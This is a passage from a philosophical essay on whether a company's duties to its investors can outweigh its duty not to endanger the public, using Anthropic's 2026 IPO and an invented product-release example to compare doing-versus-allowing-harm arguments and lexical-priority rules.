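# When Duties to Investors Conflict with Duties Not to Endanger the Public

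## What a company owes its investors and the people it endangers

A company takes on obligations to the people who invest in it. Like anyone else, it also has a duty not to put others in serious danger without good reason. Its managers can usually honour both, because dangerous products tend to bring lawsuits and drive away customers, which hurts investors too. But sometimes managers can deliver the return the company promised investors only by exposing strangers to a risk of death. Carmakers, drug companies and chemical companies have all faced versions of this problem, and business ethicists have not agreed on an answer.

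A recent case is the stock market debut of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The company raised $81.3 billion from investors in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It had warned them in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Anthropic was asking people to fund a business that it said might contribute to a disaster for everyone, including people who would never own a share.

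Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) acknowledges that the company is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. This requirement leaves open what directors should do when those interests conflict. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come if public benefit became costly.

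### What investors can claim

Investors' claims rest partly on contract and partly on fiduciary duty, and managers have much more room under fiduciary duty than under contract.

A contract fixes particular terms, such as a repayment date or a first claim on the money if someone buys the company. *In re Trados*, a 2013 Delaware court ruling, concerned a translation software company whose venture investors had such a claim. By 2005, their preferred stock entitled them to the first $57.9 million left for stockholders in a sale. A competitor bought the company that year for $60 million. Managers and other employees took $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the preferred stockholders took the remaining $52.2 million or so, and the common stockholders got nothing. One common stockholder sued the directors for disloyalty. The court explained that the preferred stockholders' special rights were contractual.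 The company had to honour those rights, but its directors had no further duty to make them as valuable as possible. Where the directors had discretion, they generally had to use it for the common stockholders, who receive whatever is left after the company has met its fixed commitments.

That further duty is a fiduciary duty, which requires someone entrusted with another person's affairs to act loyally and carefully for them. Myron Steele, then chief justice of Delaware, divided it into three parts in a talk that Schulman described in *Fiduciary Duty vs. Shareholder Empowerment* (2011). Loyalty means acting in the other person's interest rather than one's own. Independence means judging objectively and being able to show it. Care means acting as prudently as a reasonable person would.

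Shareholders need this protection because they have few others. Loewenstein and Geyer, in *Shareholder Primacy and the Moral Obligation of Directors* (2021), point out that employees and suppliers can look to contracts to define their rights, whereas shareholders have no explicit contract for a return and depend on the directors to produce one. Shareholders also cannot normally ask for their money back. They have to find a buyer for their shares, and the original capital stays in the company. The moral case for investors therefore holds without any special sympathy for the rich, because investors handed over money in reliance on other people's undertakings and can neither withdraw it nor easily watch what managers do with it.

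Some legal language can be misread as requiring managers to maximise profit whatever the consequences. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (Michigan, 1919), the court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. Loewenstein and Geyer treat the case as a landmark for shareholder primacy, the theory that directors' fiduciary duty is to promote shareholder wealth. In *Trados*, the court also described the directors' task as maximising the company's value for its stockholders.

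But the court in *Trados* meant value over the long term. Directors may pay higher wages or give to charity if they can defend the spending as eventually good for the company. They must stay within the law, so no stockholder has a claim to the profits of an illegal act. They need not follow the wishes of a majority of stockholders. They owe an honest and informed effort, and they can meet that duty even if the effort fails. Contract law gives even less support to the idea that a company must put profit above everything else, since an investor who bargained for a date or a payment is entitled to that and not to the largest possible profit.

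These limits protect outsiders only up to a point. A delay that spares the company a ruinous accident may well benefit stockholders in the long run, and then there is no conflict. The case is harder when a danger is legal and profitable, even over the long run. Outsiders then get little protection under the *Trados* court's account of the duty, because it allows directors to consider other people's interests only as a means to the stockholders' own.

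### How far managers' discretion reaches

In practice, directors have more freedom than that account suggests, because of the business judgment rule. Loewenstein and Geyer explain that under this rule, courts do not review directors' business decisions unless the shareholder who sues proves that the directors had a conflict of interest or utterly failed to inform themselves. Courts almost never second-guess a decision that the directors can justify as good for the company, unless it had no rational basis. For instance, a board may turn down the highest bidder for the company and sell to a lower one that promises to look after the employees, on the theory that employees commit themselves to a firm that does so.

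In ACC Docket's *The Shareholder Primacy Myth and Deflected Moral Compasses*, compliance consultant Jim Nortz uses the rule to argue that American corporate law has never imposed an enforceable duty to maximise profit or share price. Informed directors with no personal stake can reject a profitable strategy because it might harm the community, or refuse to pay dividends that shareholders demand. When Nortz asked a class of business students, almost all believed that the law required profit maximisation. He worries that managers who believe this will neglect safety and honesty because they think they have no choice.

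Nortz is right about enforcement, but he overstates the point if he means that directors have no such duty. The *Trados* court distinguished the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when they are sued. The standard of review is always more forgiving. Gold likewise observes in *Pernicious Loyalty* (2021) that the business judgment rule relaxes the enforcement of loyalty without changing the obligation itself. A director who delays a profitable product for the public's sake will therefore probably win in court, but that does not show that she was loyal to investors. The same protection covers a director who informs herself and then decides to release the product. Legal discretion does not settle what a director morally ought to do, and it does not cancel a contract that the company has signed.

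Gold discusses loyalty that is valuable in general but harmful in a particular case. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Einer Elhauge in which clear-cutting a forest is legal and profitable but environmentally irresponsible. A director devoted to shareholder wealth has a reason to clear-cut, and the same devotion makes her a good fiduciary the rest of the time. Gold is wary of letting fiduciaries set loyalty aside whenever they judge that it would harm society. Outsiders find it hard to monitor a manager with broad discretion, and a manager who may disregard investors for the public good could also do so for her own benefit and call it the public good. He tentatively prefers narrow, targeted limits on loyalty, and accepts that they will not prevent all harmful loyalty.

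Investors' interests partly overlap with the public's, because many investors own a slice of the whole market, and a company that damages the wider economy damages their other holdings. A stockholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, made this argument in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) and lost. The court held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that directors may still consider the interests of diversified investors, and that the business judgment rule will protect them if they do. Even if the stockholder had won, the conflict would remain, because the argument only helps people who own shares and an accident endangers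 people with no investments just as much.

### What a mission adds

Many companies also publicly adopt a mission, a purpose beyond profit. Some missions are little more than slogans. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the motto had no legal force. Other missions are part of the company's legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public benefit alongside its stockholders' returns. Its stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

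A mission of this kind can give directors a reason to turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached the directors' fiduciary duties. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, the directors might have had to consider more than the price.

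A company's mission can also favour speed over caution. A company whose mission is to cure a disease has a reason to hurry apart from profit, because patients die while it waits. A company may also believe that the world will be safer if it, rather than a less careful rival, has the most advanced technology, which makes its safety mission a reason to move fast. Anthropic's filing has elements of both caution and haste, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The company describes a mission of bringing the world safely through the arrival of powerful AI. But Mowshowitz takes its core business plan to be using AI to speed up AI research, finds that the company expects to lose to competitors otherwise, and concludes that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

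Missions are also hard to measure. Accountants can check a company's profit, but nobody has a comparable test for whether it benefits humanity. Kreps suggested to Ortutay that people inside Silicon Valley may be too convinced of their own good works to ask the right questions about them. A manager who wants to release a product early can usually find a sincere mission-based argument for doing so. The mission therefore has to be considered separately from the duty to the people in danger and cannot replace it.

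### Endangerment and priority rules

To endanger people is to expose them to a serious risk of harm. A driver who speeds through a crossing endangers the pedestrians on it even if the car misses them all. The non-endangerment duty is the duty not to expose other people to such a risk without adequate justification. It allows some risk, because nearly everything worth doing, including ordinary driving, carries some risk to someone.

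People have a claim not to be endangered by a company even if they have never bought anything from it or signed a contract with it, but they have few of the protections that investors get. Chakravorti argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that AI needs a second prospectus written for the public, because Anthropic's contains 69,800 words on what could go wrong for investors and little about the risks to everyone else. Compensation may not be available either. Nolan noted Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. No payment can compensate people who are killed, so the duty can protect the public only if it affects what the company does before an accident.

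Philosophers call a duty *pro tanto* when it has real weight but another duty can outweigh it. Suppose someone promises to return a borrowed van by noon but is late because they stopped to drive an injured cyclist to hospital. The promise mattered, so they owe the van's owner an explanation, but the cyclist's need mattered more. Obligations to investors are pro tanto on almost any view. It is much more controversial whether the non-endangerment duty is also pro tanto, so that a large enough loss to investors could outweigh it. In the duty's own wording, the dispute is over whether keeping a promise to investors could ever be an "adequate justification" for exposing strangers to a serious risk.

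A priority rule is a rule for which of two duties to act on when both cannot be met. Three such rules are the main candidates here:

- Lexical priority puts safety always first: investors' claims count only once the company has fully met its non-endangerment duty, however much money is involved.
- Threshold deontology puts safety first until enough is at stake: the prohibition on endangering people holds until breaking it would prevent a sufficiently great harm.
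- Balancing gives neither duty a fixed rank: managers give each one a weight in the case at hand and act on the heavier.

### The release example

An invented case makes it easier to see where these rules lead to different decisions. A company has promised its investors that it will release a new product this year. Its managers then learn that releasing it now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 100,000 of the 300 million people exposed to it. If they wait a year and do more safety work, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, but the delay breaks the promise and costs the investors $4 billion. In this case, the estimates are sound and the managers have no third option.

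In a mission version of the example, the product treats a fatal disease, and if the company delays the release by a year, 2,000 patients will die who would be saved by a release now. Everything else is the same.

| | Release now | Release after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths from the accident | 100 | 10 |
| Average risk of death per person exposed | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30 million |
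| Cost of delay to investors | None | $4 billion |
| Patients who die during the delay (mission version only) | None | 2,000 |

The expected number of deaths is the chance of the accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill. This is 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 for a release now and 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10 after a year's delay, so releasing now adds 90 expected deaths. The delay costs $4 billion, or about $44 million per expected death avoided.

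Expected deaths are an average. Either an accident kills 100,000 people or nobody dies, so no actual outcome involves 90 deaths. Even if the company releases now, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies in an accident. Delaying lowers the chance of an accident by 9 in 10,000, so the investors would give up a certain $4 billion for a change that will most likely make no difference. For each of the 300 million people exposed, releasing now adds, on average, a 3 in 10 million risk of death.

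The mission version reverses the comparison of deaths. Waiting avoids 90 expected deaths from the accident, but 2,000 patients die in the meantime, so releasing now means 1,910 fewer expected deaths overall. The patients' deaths are also certain if the company waits, while the accident is unlikely either way. But nearly all of the 300 million people who bear the risk do not have the disease, so they would not benefit from the treatment.

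## Whether duties not to harm outrank duties to benefit

In the release example, a company can release its product now and add 90 expected deaths, or wait a year and cost its investors $4 billion. Many people would say that it should wait, because killing people is worse than failing to make money for someone. Spelled out, that thought is an argument with three premises:

1. Releasing the product now exposes people to a serious risk of death, and exposing people to such a risk is a way of doing them harm.
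2. Waiting only withholds a benefit from the investors.
3. Doing harm is harder to justify than withholding a benefit.

If all three are true, the company needs a much stronger justification for releasing now than for waiting. This matters most in the mission version of the example, where 2,000 patients die during the delay and a simple count of deaths favours release. If harming is harder to justify than failing to help, the company may have to wait even in that case.

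### Foot's cases

Philippa Foot did much to start the modern debate about the third premise. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), she compared two people who must each choose between one death and five. The driver of a runaway tram can steer it away from a track where five men are working and onto a track where one man is. Rioters will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a crime, and a judge can stop them only by having an innocent man framed and executed. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man, and most are appalled at what the judge would have to do.

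Foot argued that the driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers. He has negative duties to everyone on both tracks, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge does not have to injure anyone. He would be breaking a negative duty to carry out a positive duty to rescue the hostages, and the duty to rescue people is generally less strict than the duty not to injure them.

The judge aims at a death and the driver only foresees one, but Foot used a hospital case to argue that this is not the real difference between them. Doctors can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they cannot move. Making the gas seems wrong, even though nobody aims at this patient's death or has any use for it. The case matters for companies because they do not aim at accidents either. Foot also mentioned real merchants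 who sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous. They could have said that nobody's death was part of their plan, but she thought that law and morality would both count them as murderers, and that earning a living could not justify what they did. Paying investors seems no better as a justification. The merchants knew that their oil was poisonous, though, while the company in the release example is 99.9% confident that no accident will happen.

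Foot held that even very strict positive duties weigh less than a negative duty. A parent, for example, may not commit murder to feed her starving children. If that duty cannot justify murder, an obligation to investors is unlikely to. But Foot did not claim that it is always wrong to injure one person to help others, and she treated cases with a great many lives at stake separately.

### Why harming might be harder to justify

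Foot mostly described a pattern in people's judgments. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to justify that pattern by appealing to rights. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he considered a person trapped on a road in a world where others are allowed to run him over whenever they would gain more than he would lose. The balance of gains and losses would settle every case, so his refusal would never matter. Quinn concluded that the man's body would in effect belong to the community, because it is his own only if his say over it can override other people's greater needs.

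Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's argument supports having some strong rights, but not negative rights in particular. A moral code that gave priority to rights over the upper half of the body would be arbitrary, but she could not see that Quinn's rationale for giving priority to negative rights was any better.

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tried to fill this gap. In her main example, Bob has a snakebite and will die unless he gets to hospital soon. In one case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could block it with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late. In the other case, the boulder is blocking Bob's road, and he can get past only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor. Most people think Bob may refuse to block the boulder but may not push it, although Victor would die and Bob would live if he did either.

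Woollard argues that pushing the boulder intrudes on what belongs to Victor, while requiring Bob to block it would intrude on what belongs to Bob. Something belongs to a person only if others may not damage it without his consent and he does not have to give it up whenever someone else needs it more. A rule that treated harming and allowing harm alike could not provide both protections. If everyone had to prevent injuries to Victor as strictly as they must avoid causing them, their bodies would be at Victor's disposal.

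On this account, the protection is strong but not absolute. It is also stricter for people's bodies than for their other belongings, which counts against investors who reply that their money belongs to them.

### Rachels, Kagan and the replies

James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. If Rachels is right, then in the mission version the patients who die waiting count as much as people killed in an accident, and the company should probably release the treatment.

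Quinn replies that how hard an act is to justify is a separate question from how bad it is without justification. The police can enter a home on grounds that would not be enough for an ordinary citizen, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a burglary. Similarly, killing could take more to justify than letting die, even though Smith and Jones, who have no justification, are equally wicked. Frances Kamm doubts that they are equally wicked. She thinks that if killing the man responsible would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

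Shelly Kagan found a different fault in Rachels's method, which assumes that if a factor matters morally, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Factors can interact, so a distinction that makes no difference between the two murderous cousins may still matter in other cases.

Kagan opposes the distinction, however, and he also argued that nobody can define it satisfactorily. One possible definition is that an agent does harm when the harm would not have happened had he never existed. Kagan's counterexample is a new king who refuses food to his destitute younger brother. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, yet the king only lets him starve. Another possible definition is that an agent does harm when the harm would not have happened had he acted differently. By that test, a man who could save someone from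 drowning but only watches has also done harm, so the distinction disappears.

On Woollard's alternative account, an agent does harm when his behaviour is part of the sequence of events that leads to the harm. The rolling boulder is part of that sequence, while the absence of a wall to stop it is only a background condition. A review of her later book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, argues that her account still seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm, so the boundary remains in dispute. This matters less for a company whose own product kills people, which is about as clear a case of doing harm as a company can produce. The company would still be doing harm even if a rival was about to release something just as dangerous. In Howard-Snyder's example, a Gestapo torturer kills his victim, rather than letting the victim die, even though a colleague would have done the same job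 if the torturer had stayed at home.

The tram case also raises a problem for Foot's view. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander who can divert the tram or do nothing. The bystander must choose between killing one person and letting five die. Many people think she may divert the tram, although Thomson later changed her mind. Derek Parfit took such cases to show that it does not matter whom a threat is already heading towards. Kamm replied with a version that has five people on each track. If harming were no worse than failing to help, the bystander could do either, but clearly she must leave the tram alone. In any case, a company that releases a risky treatment creates a new danger, as the doctors would by making the gas, whereas the bystander redirects an existing one.

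### Whether investors suffer a harm too

The second premise, that waiting only withholds a benefit, is most plausible if the $4 billion is profit that the company has not yet made. But investors may answer that they invested because of a promise, and that breaking it injures them. Foot's categories do not settle whether it does. She borrowed them from the jurist John Salmond, who described negative rights as rights not to be harmed and positive rights as rights to be benefited. She admitted that some duties are not so closely connected with harm or benefit.

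Mejia (2019), in *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy*, observes that breaking a promise or contract can wrong someone without harming them. A borrower who repays a loan a day late has broken his word even if the lender didn't need the money that day. Investors could therefore have a real grievance without being harmed.

Woollard's account suggests asking whose money it is. Suppose an accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of a client's income to save people in a poor village, and the client stops him. She only allows the villagers to come to harm, because the money was hers. If it had already belonged to the villagers, taking it would have done them harm. Woollard thinks the owner of an account also only allows harm if she cuts off interest that the villagers have lived on for over a year, though she may have to give them notice. Hoped-for profits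 resemble that interest. Investors may have planned around them, and the company may owe them a warning, but the money is not theirs yet. A repayment that has already fallen due is closer to being the investors' own.

The choice of words can distort this judgment. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first plan was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When it was described as letting 400 die, only 22% did. A company can likewise describe a delay as a $4 billion loss to investors or as a gain that is $4 billion smaller. Some critics suspect that the distinction between harming and not helping comes from people disliking losses more than missed gains. Kamm answers with the case of a driver who is rushing five healthy people to hospital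 for an antivenom they will soon need, and who can arrive in time only by running over someone in the road. All six stand to lose their lives, so a dislike of losses doesn't explain why running the person over still seems wrong.

Even if missing the return does harm investors, that does not show that the company should release the product. Like the tram driver, the company would have negative duties to both groups and would have to choose the lesser injury. Woollard's stricter protection for bodies would then favour the people in danger. But because the company would be comparing two harms, the distinction between harm and benefit would no longer help it decide.

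### Whether a special obligation can license harm

Investors can also argue that their claim is stronger because it is a special obligation, which the company owes to them and not to people in general. A parent may feed her own child before a stranger's, so perhaps a company may put its investors first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* describes how outsiders object to such claims by asking why some people should get more just because they have a special relationship with someone. Outsiders have more reason to object when the relationship would endanger them than when it would only reduce their share of someone's help.

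The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that special ties can add to what people owe their associates but cannot reduce what they owe everyone else. A father may spend all his savings on his daughter's education, but he may not rob the neighbours to pay for it. In *The bounds of nationalism* (1996), Pogge applied similar reasoning to countries, arguing that the priority governments may give their own citizens is limited in scope and does not justify existing international inequalities. He relies on a ranking of duties much like Foot's. According to Debra Satz's 2005 Carnegie Council review of his work, he holds that obligations not to harm apply universally and are stronger than obligations to help.

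Some philosophers disagree, arguing that duties to family or friends can occasionally override general duties. Their examples tend to involve relationships that are valuable for their own sake. Most people invest for the return, so it would be surprising if a duty to investors could justify an act that a duty to one's own child could not.

*Loopholes in moralities* (Pogge, 1992) gives a further reason for doubt. Suppose a moral code forbids people to carry out a harmful policy themselves but lets a dedicated agent do it for them. Anyone who wants the policy then has an incentive to hire an agent. If managers' duties to investors allowed them to endanger people, investors could avoid their own duties not to endanger people by appointing managers.

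The business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster closed this loophole in 1991, in a passage that Mejia quotes. He argued that people cannot expect an agent to behave less ethically than they would expect themselves to behave. Investors therefore cannot give managers a moral permission that the investors themselves lack. In the release example, suppose the investors ran the company themselves. They would have made no promise to anyone, and their only reason for an early release would be $4 billion for themselves. If that would not justify adding 90 expected deaths, the managers cannot justify it by saying that they are acting for the investors. The principle does not show how much risk owners may impose for profit, only that the permitted amount does not grow when they hire someone to act for them.

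Mejia agrees with Goodpaster about permissions but thinks Goodpaster passes too many of shareholders' duties on to managers. Mejia separates obligations that people must always meet, such as not murdering anyone, from those that leave some choice about when and how to act, such as giving to charity. In his view, managers inherit all the obligations of the first kind that bind shareholders as shareholders. They generally do not inherit the duty of charity, because shareholders differ in what they can afford and which causes they care about, and can make their own donations. One example is Texaco's oil extraction in Ecuador. Villagers there reported dead livestock, and their water contained high levels of carcinogens. By one account, the company broke no law or contract there. Mejia argues that no moral shareholder would feel entitled to profit from such damage, so managers may not pursue that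 profit for them.

In the mission version, Mejia's account could put strict duties on both sides. He finds it plausible that some duties of rescue also leave no choice, and mentions the drug company Merck, which donated the medicine Mectizan and was uniquely placed to meet a serious need without great sacrifice by its shareholders. A company with the only treatment for a fatal disease might have such a duty to its patients, and the account has no rule for ranking that duty against the duty not to endanger others.

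Legal scholars have made a similar argument about fiduciary duty. Rogge (2021), in *Humanity Constrains Loyalty*, argues that human rights limit what corporate loyalty can require in the first place. On his view, directors do not need authorization under company law to respect those rights.

### When other people misuse the product

A company may also sell a product that is safe when honest people use it but that a criminal uses to kill people. Foot would probably have called the sale enabling, which she described as removing an obstacle that holds back a train of events, like opening a door and letting an animal out. She counted enabling as a way of allowing harm, so the company's duty would be weaker than if its product had killed people by itself.

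Woollard similarly notes that people do not usually say that someone has done a harm if it came about wholly through another person's independent will. But the will must be independent, so a poisoner still kills if an innocent servant delivers the food, and Elizabeth I killed Mary, Queen of Scots, although someone else wielded the axe on her orders. A company therefore cannot deny doing harm by pointing to customers who caused injuries by following its instructions.

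According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think that people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. On their view, the argument for delay would be weaker if the 100,000 deaths would result from deliberate misuse, but the company would still have to accept a substantial loss to prevent them.

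Woollard's discussion of guns suggests that a company cannot defend removing a safeguard from its own dangerous product by saying that it only stopped providing help it was free to withdraw. In most guns, pulling the trigger moves a catch that holds back a spring, so a gunman could claim that he only removed a barrier that belonged to him. Woollard answers that the catch helps to create the threat, and that stopping one's own property from threatening people does not count as doing them a favour.

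Some companies discover a danger only after the product is on sale. Nathan Hanna considers someone who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. He thinks the poisoner must give the warning even if she could save five other people from drowning instead, but that she may not drive over an unconscious stranger to deliver it, even if five people are about to drink. If he is right, a company should recall a dangerous product before it spends the money on other good works, but some ways of getting the product back would still be wrong.

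### Whether a risk wrongs anyone if no harm follows

The first premise equates endangering people with harming them, but releasing the product will most likely hurt nobody. If the accident does happen, the company will have harmed people, however low the odds were. Someone who poisons another person's meals has killed him if he dies, even if he had a 20% chance of surviving. It is harder to say what the company has done to the 300 million people if there is no accident.

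John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, argues that imposing a risk on people can wrong them by taking away safe options, which reduces their control over their lives. Sven Ove Hansson, who works on the ethics of risk, starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits the person exposed. Critics can reply that someone who never hears of a risk and never suffers from it has lost nothing. That reply is fairly strong against Oberdiek when the added risk is only 3 in 10 million, because a risk that small takes away very little. It is weaker against Hansson, who can still ask whether the people at risk get anything in return.

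The argument for delay does not depend on settling this. Managers have to decide before they know whether there will be an accident, and a strong reason not to kill people is also a reason not to risk killing them. The first premise therefore need only be that an early release creates a chance that the company will do serious harm. The reason to wait presumably weakens as that chance shrinks.

The duty not to harm has to permit some acts that lead to harm, or hardly anything would be permissible. Foot remarks that a country may raise its level of education even if statistics predict that more suicides will follow. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill generalize the problem. Almost anything people do may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is especially hard to justify, people should apparently do as little as possible. According to Woollard, Howard-Snyder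 and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Mogensen and MacAskill argue that unforeseeable benefits don't cancel this out, because doing good has no special weight to match. Charlotte Unruh's solution is that doing harm is especially hard to justify only if the act raises someone's risk ex ante. Ordinary errands then cause no difficulty, since nobody can say whose risk they raise. The early release does raise known people's risk, by an amount that the managers have estimated.

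### What ranking the asymmetry supports

The difference between harming and failing to help supports a strong presumption in favour of the people in danger, but not an absolute priority for safety. Foot disclaimed any absolute rule, Quinn held only that rights against harm are much harder to override than rights to be helped, and Woollard says that her constraint against doing harm is not absolute.

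In the ordinary version of the release example, the presumption favours waiting. The investors' loss is financial and may not be a harm at all, and their relationship with the managers does not entitle the managers to do what the investors could not rightly do themselves. The investors' best remaining argument is that a risk of 1 in 3 million to each person is too small to count as endangerment. The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not settle whether this is right, because it does not determine whether to consider the risk to each person or the total of 90 expected deaths.

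The mission version is harder. Releasing the treatment now would save 2,000 patients but would be expected to kill 90 people, which is about 22 saved for each one killed. Foot's judge would save only five by killing one, and most people think he should refuse. If the presumption means that a company must save at least 10 people for each one it kills, it should release the treatment, but if the figure is 50, it should wait. None of these philosophers gives a figure, either directly or through the cases they discuss.

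## Putting safety absolutely first

A company that counts harm as worse than a missed benefit has a strong reason to wait, but nobody has put a figure on how strong. The company can avoid needing a figure by ranking its duty not to endanger the public above its duty to investors, so that no amount of money justifies endangering anyone.

John Rawls gave this kind of ranking its usual name, a serial or "lexical" ordering, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). When principles of justice compete under such an ordering, people must fully satisfy the first before they consider the second. Rawls ranked basic liberties above economic gains in this way, so a society could not give up free speech for higher incomes. The name comes from dictionaries, which put "azure" before "bad" because of the first letter, regardless of the z.

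Martin Smith defines the relation more exactly in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. One requirement is lexically prior to another if a single violation of it is worse than any number of violations of the other. He gives each outcome a list of numbers in order of importance and ranks two outcomes by the first number on which they differ. When the outcomes are uncertain, he compares averages weighted by probability. In the release example, the first number would be expected deaths and the second the investors' loss in billions of dollars. Releasing now scores (−100, 0) and waiting scores (−10, −4). Waiting ranks higher because of the first number, and it would still rank higher if the delay cost $4 trillion.

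### Three versions of the rule

"Safety first" can mean at least three things, and they make very different demands on a company:

- The zero-risk rule: never impose any risk of death on outsiders.
- The cut-off rule: never impose a risk above a fixed probability, whatever the return. Below that probability, managers may weigh the risk against other things.
- The least-risk rule: choose the option with the least risk, and look at returns only to break a tie.

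| | Ordinary release example | Mission version |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk rule | Never release | Never release |
| Cut-off at 1 in 5,000 | Wait a year | Wait a year |
| Cut-off at 1 in 1,000 | Ban does not apply to either option | Ban does not apply to either option |
| Least-risk rule | Wait a year | Wait a year, if only the risk from the product counts |

The zero-risk rule forbids the release even after the delay, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident remains. The result under the cut-off rule depends entirely on the cut-off and the estimated risk. If the rule bans any risk above 1 in 1,000, it does not ban an early release at exactly 1 in 1,000, and managers may then weigh the 90 extra expected deaths against the $4 billion. If the estimate were 1 in 999, they could not consider the money at all.

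The least-risk rule favours waiting only because the example gives managers just two options. If they could also shelve the product for good, the rule would require them to, because shelving it carries no risk of this accident. So whenever managers can choose not to release a product, the least-risk rule becomes the zero-risk rule.

In the mission version, life ranks above money, but much depends on which deaths go in the first entry of the list. If it includes only deaths that the product causes, the company must wait, and 2,000 patients die. If it includes deaths from any cause, releasing now is better because it leads to 1,910 fewer expected deaths.

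### Almost everything carries some risk

Keating (2019) points out in *Between absolutism and efficiency* that a strict ban on risking other people's lives would rule out driving, cycling and perhaps even walking around. Huemer (2010) generalizes the objection in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Given anyone's evidence, nearly every possible outcome has a probability above zero. If it were always wrong to risk breaking a promise, every act would be wrong, because any act might break a promise that the agent made years ago and forgot. A bakery that delivers bread by van would break the zero-risk rule, just as the company in the release example would.

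One way to avoid this problem is to apply the ban only when death is certain. Huemer answers that almost nothing is certain, so the ban would almost never apply. A company that was 99% sure its product would kill people could still weigh their deaths against its profits.

Treating a death as infinitely bad fails for a different reason. Martin Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs, each of which would cure a fatal disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% with the first, 1% with the second and 1 in 100 million with the third. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if a death is infinitely bad, any chance of one is an infinite expected loss, so the three drugs are equally bad and the doctor may use any of them. Smith's ordered lists avoid this mistake by comparing the three chances directly.

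The lists still have trouble with very small differences. Suppose the company has already waited a year, and another $4 billion of safety work would lower the chance of an accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,001. That would avoid about a thousandth of an expected death, at $4 trillion per death. The least-risk rule requires the company to pay. Returns matter only when two options carry exactly the same risk, which will hardly ever happen. Huemer describes a donor who ranks great art above improving poor people's lives, however large the improvement and however many people it reaches. As long as each extra grant has some chance of producing a masterpiece, the poor get nothing. A company could end up spending all its money on safety work in the same way.

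Rawls thought that a principle could come first only if people could fully satisfy it, since otherwise the later principles would never come into play. A society can secure equal liberty and then turn to incomes, but a company can always reduce risk further, so if safety came absolutely first, the company would never get to its duties to investors.

American regulators have found workable substitutes. Keating describes a safety standard, which requires companies to remove all *significant* risk, as with pesticide residues on food. Where that would mean shutting down something people can't do without, such as milling cotton or refining petroleum, a feasibility standard instead requires companies to reduce significant risks as far as they can without threatening the activity's long-run survival. The two standards look like softer versions of the cut-off rule and the least-risk rule, though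 Keating insists that they are ways of making trade-offs, not of forbidding them. Both are still hard on investors. Under the feasibility standard, losing $4 billion would not excuse an early release unless the loss threatened the activity itself.

### Why a cut-off gives inconsistent advice

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that a cut-off above zero cannot work as an alternative, even if zero is too strict.

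Suppose a rule bans any release with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident, and a company has ten products, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one. If the company decides on each release separately, the rule permits all ten. But the chance that at least one product causes a fatal accident is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰, or about 1 in 200, which is five times the limit. The rule would therefore forbid the same ten releases if the company treated them as a single decision.

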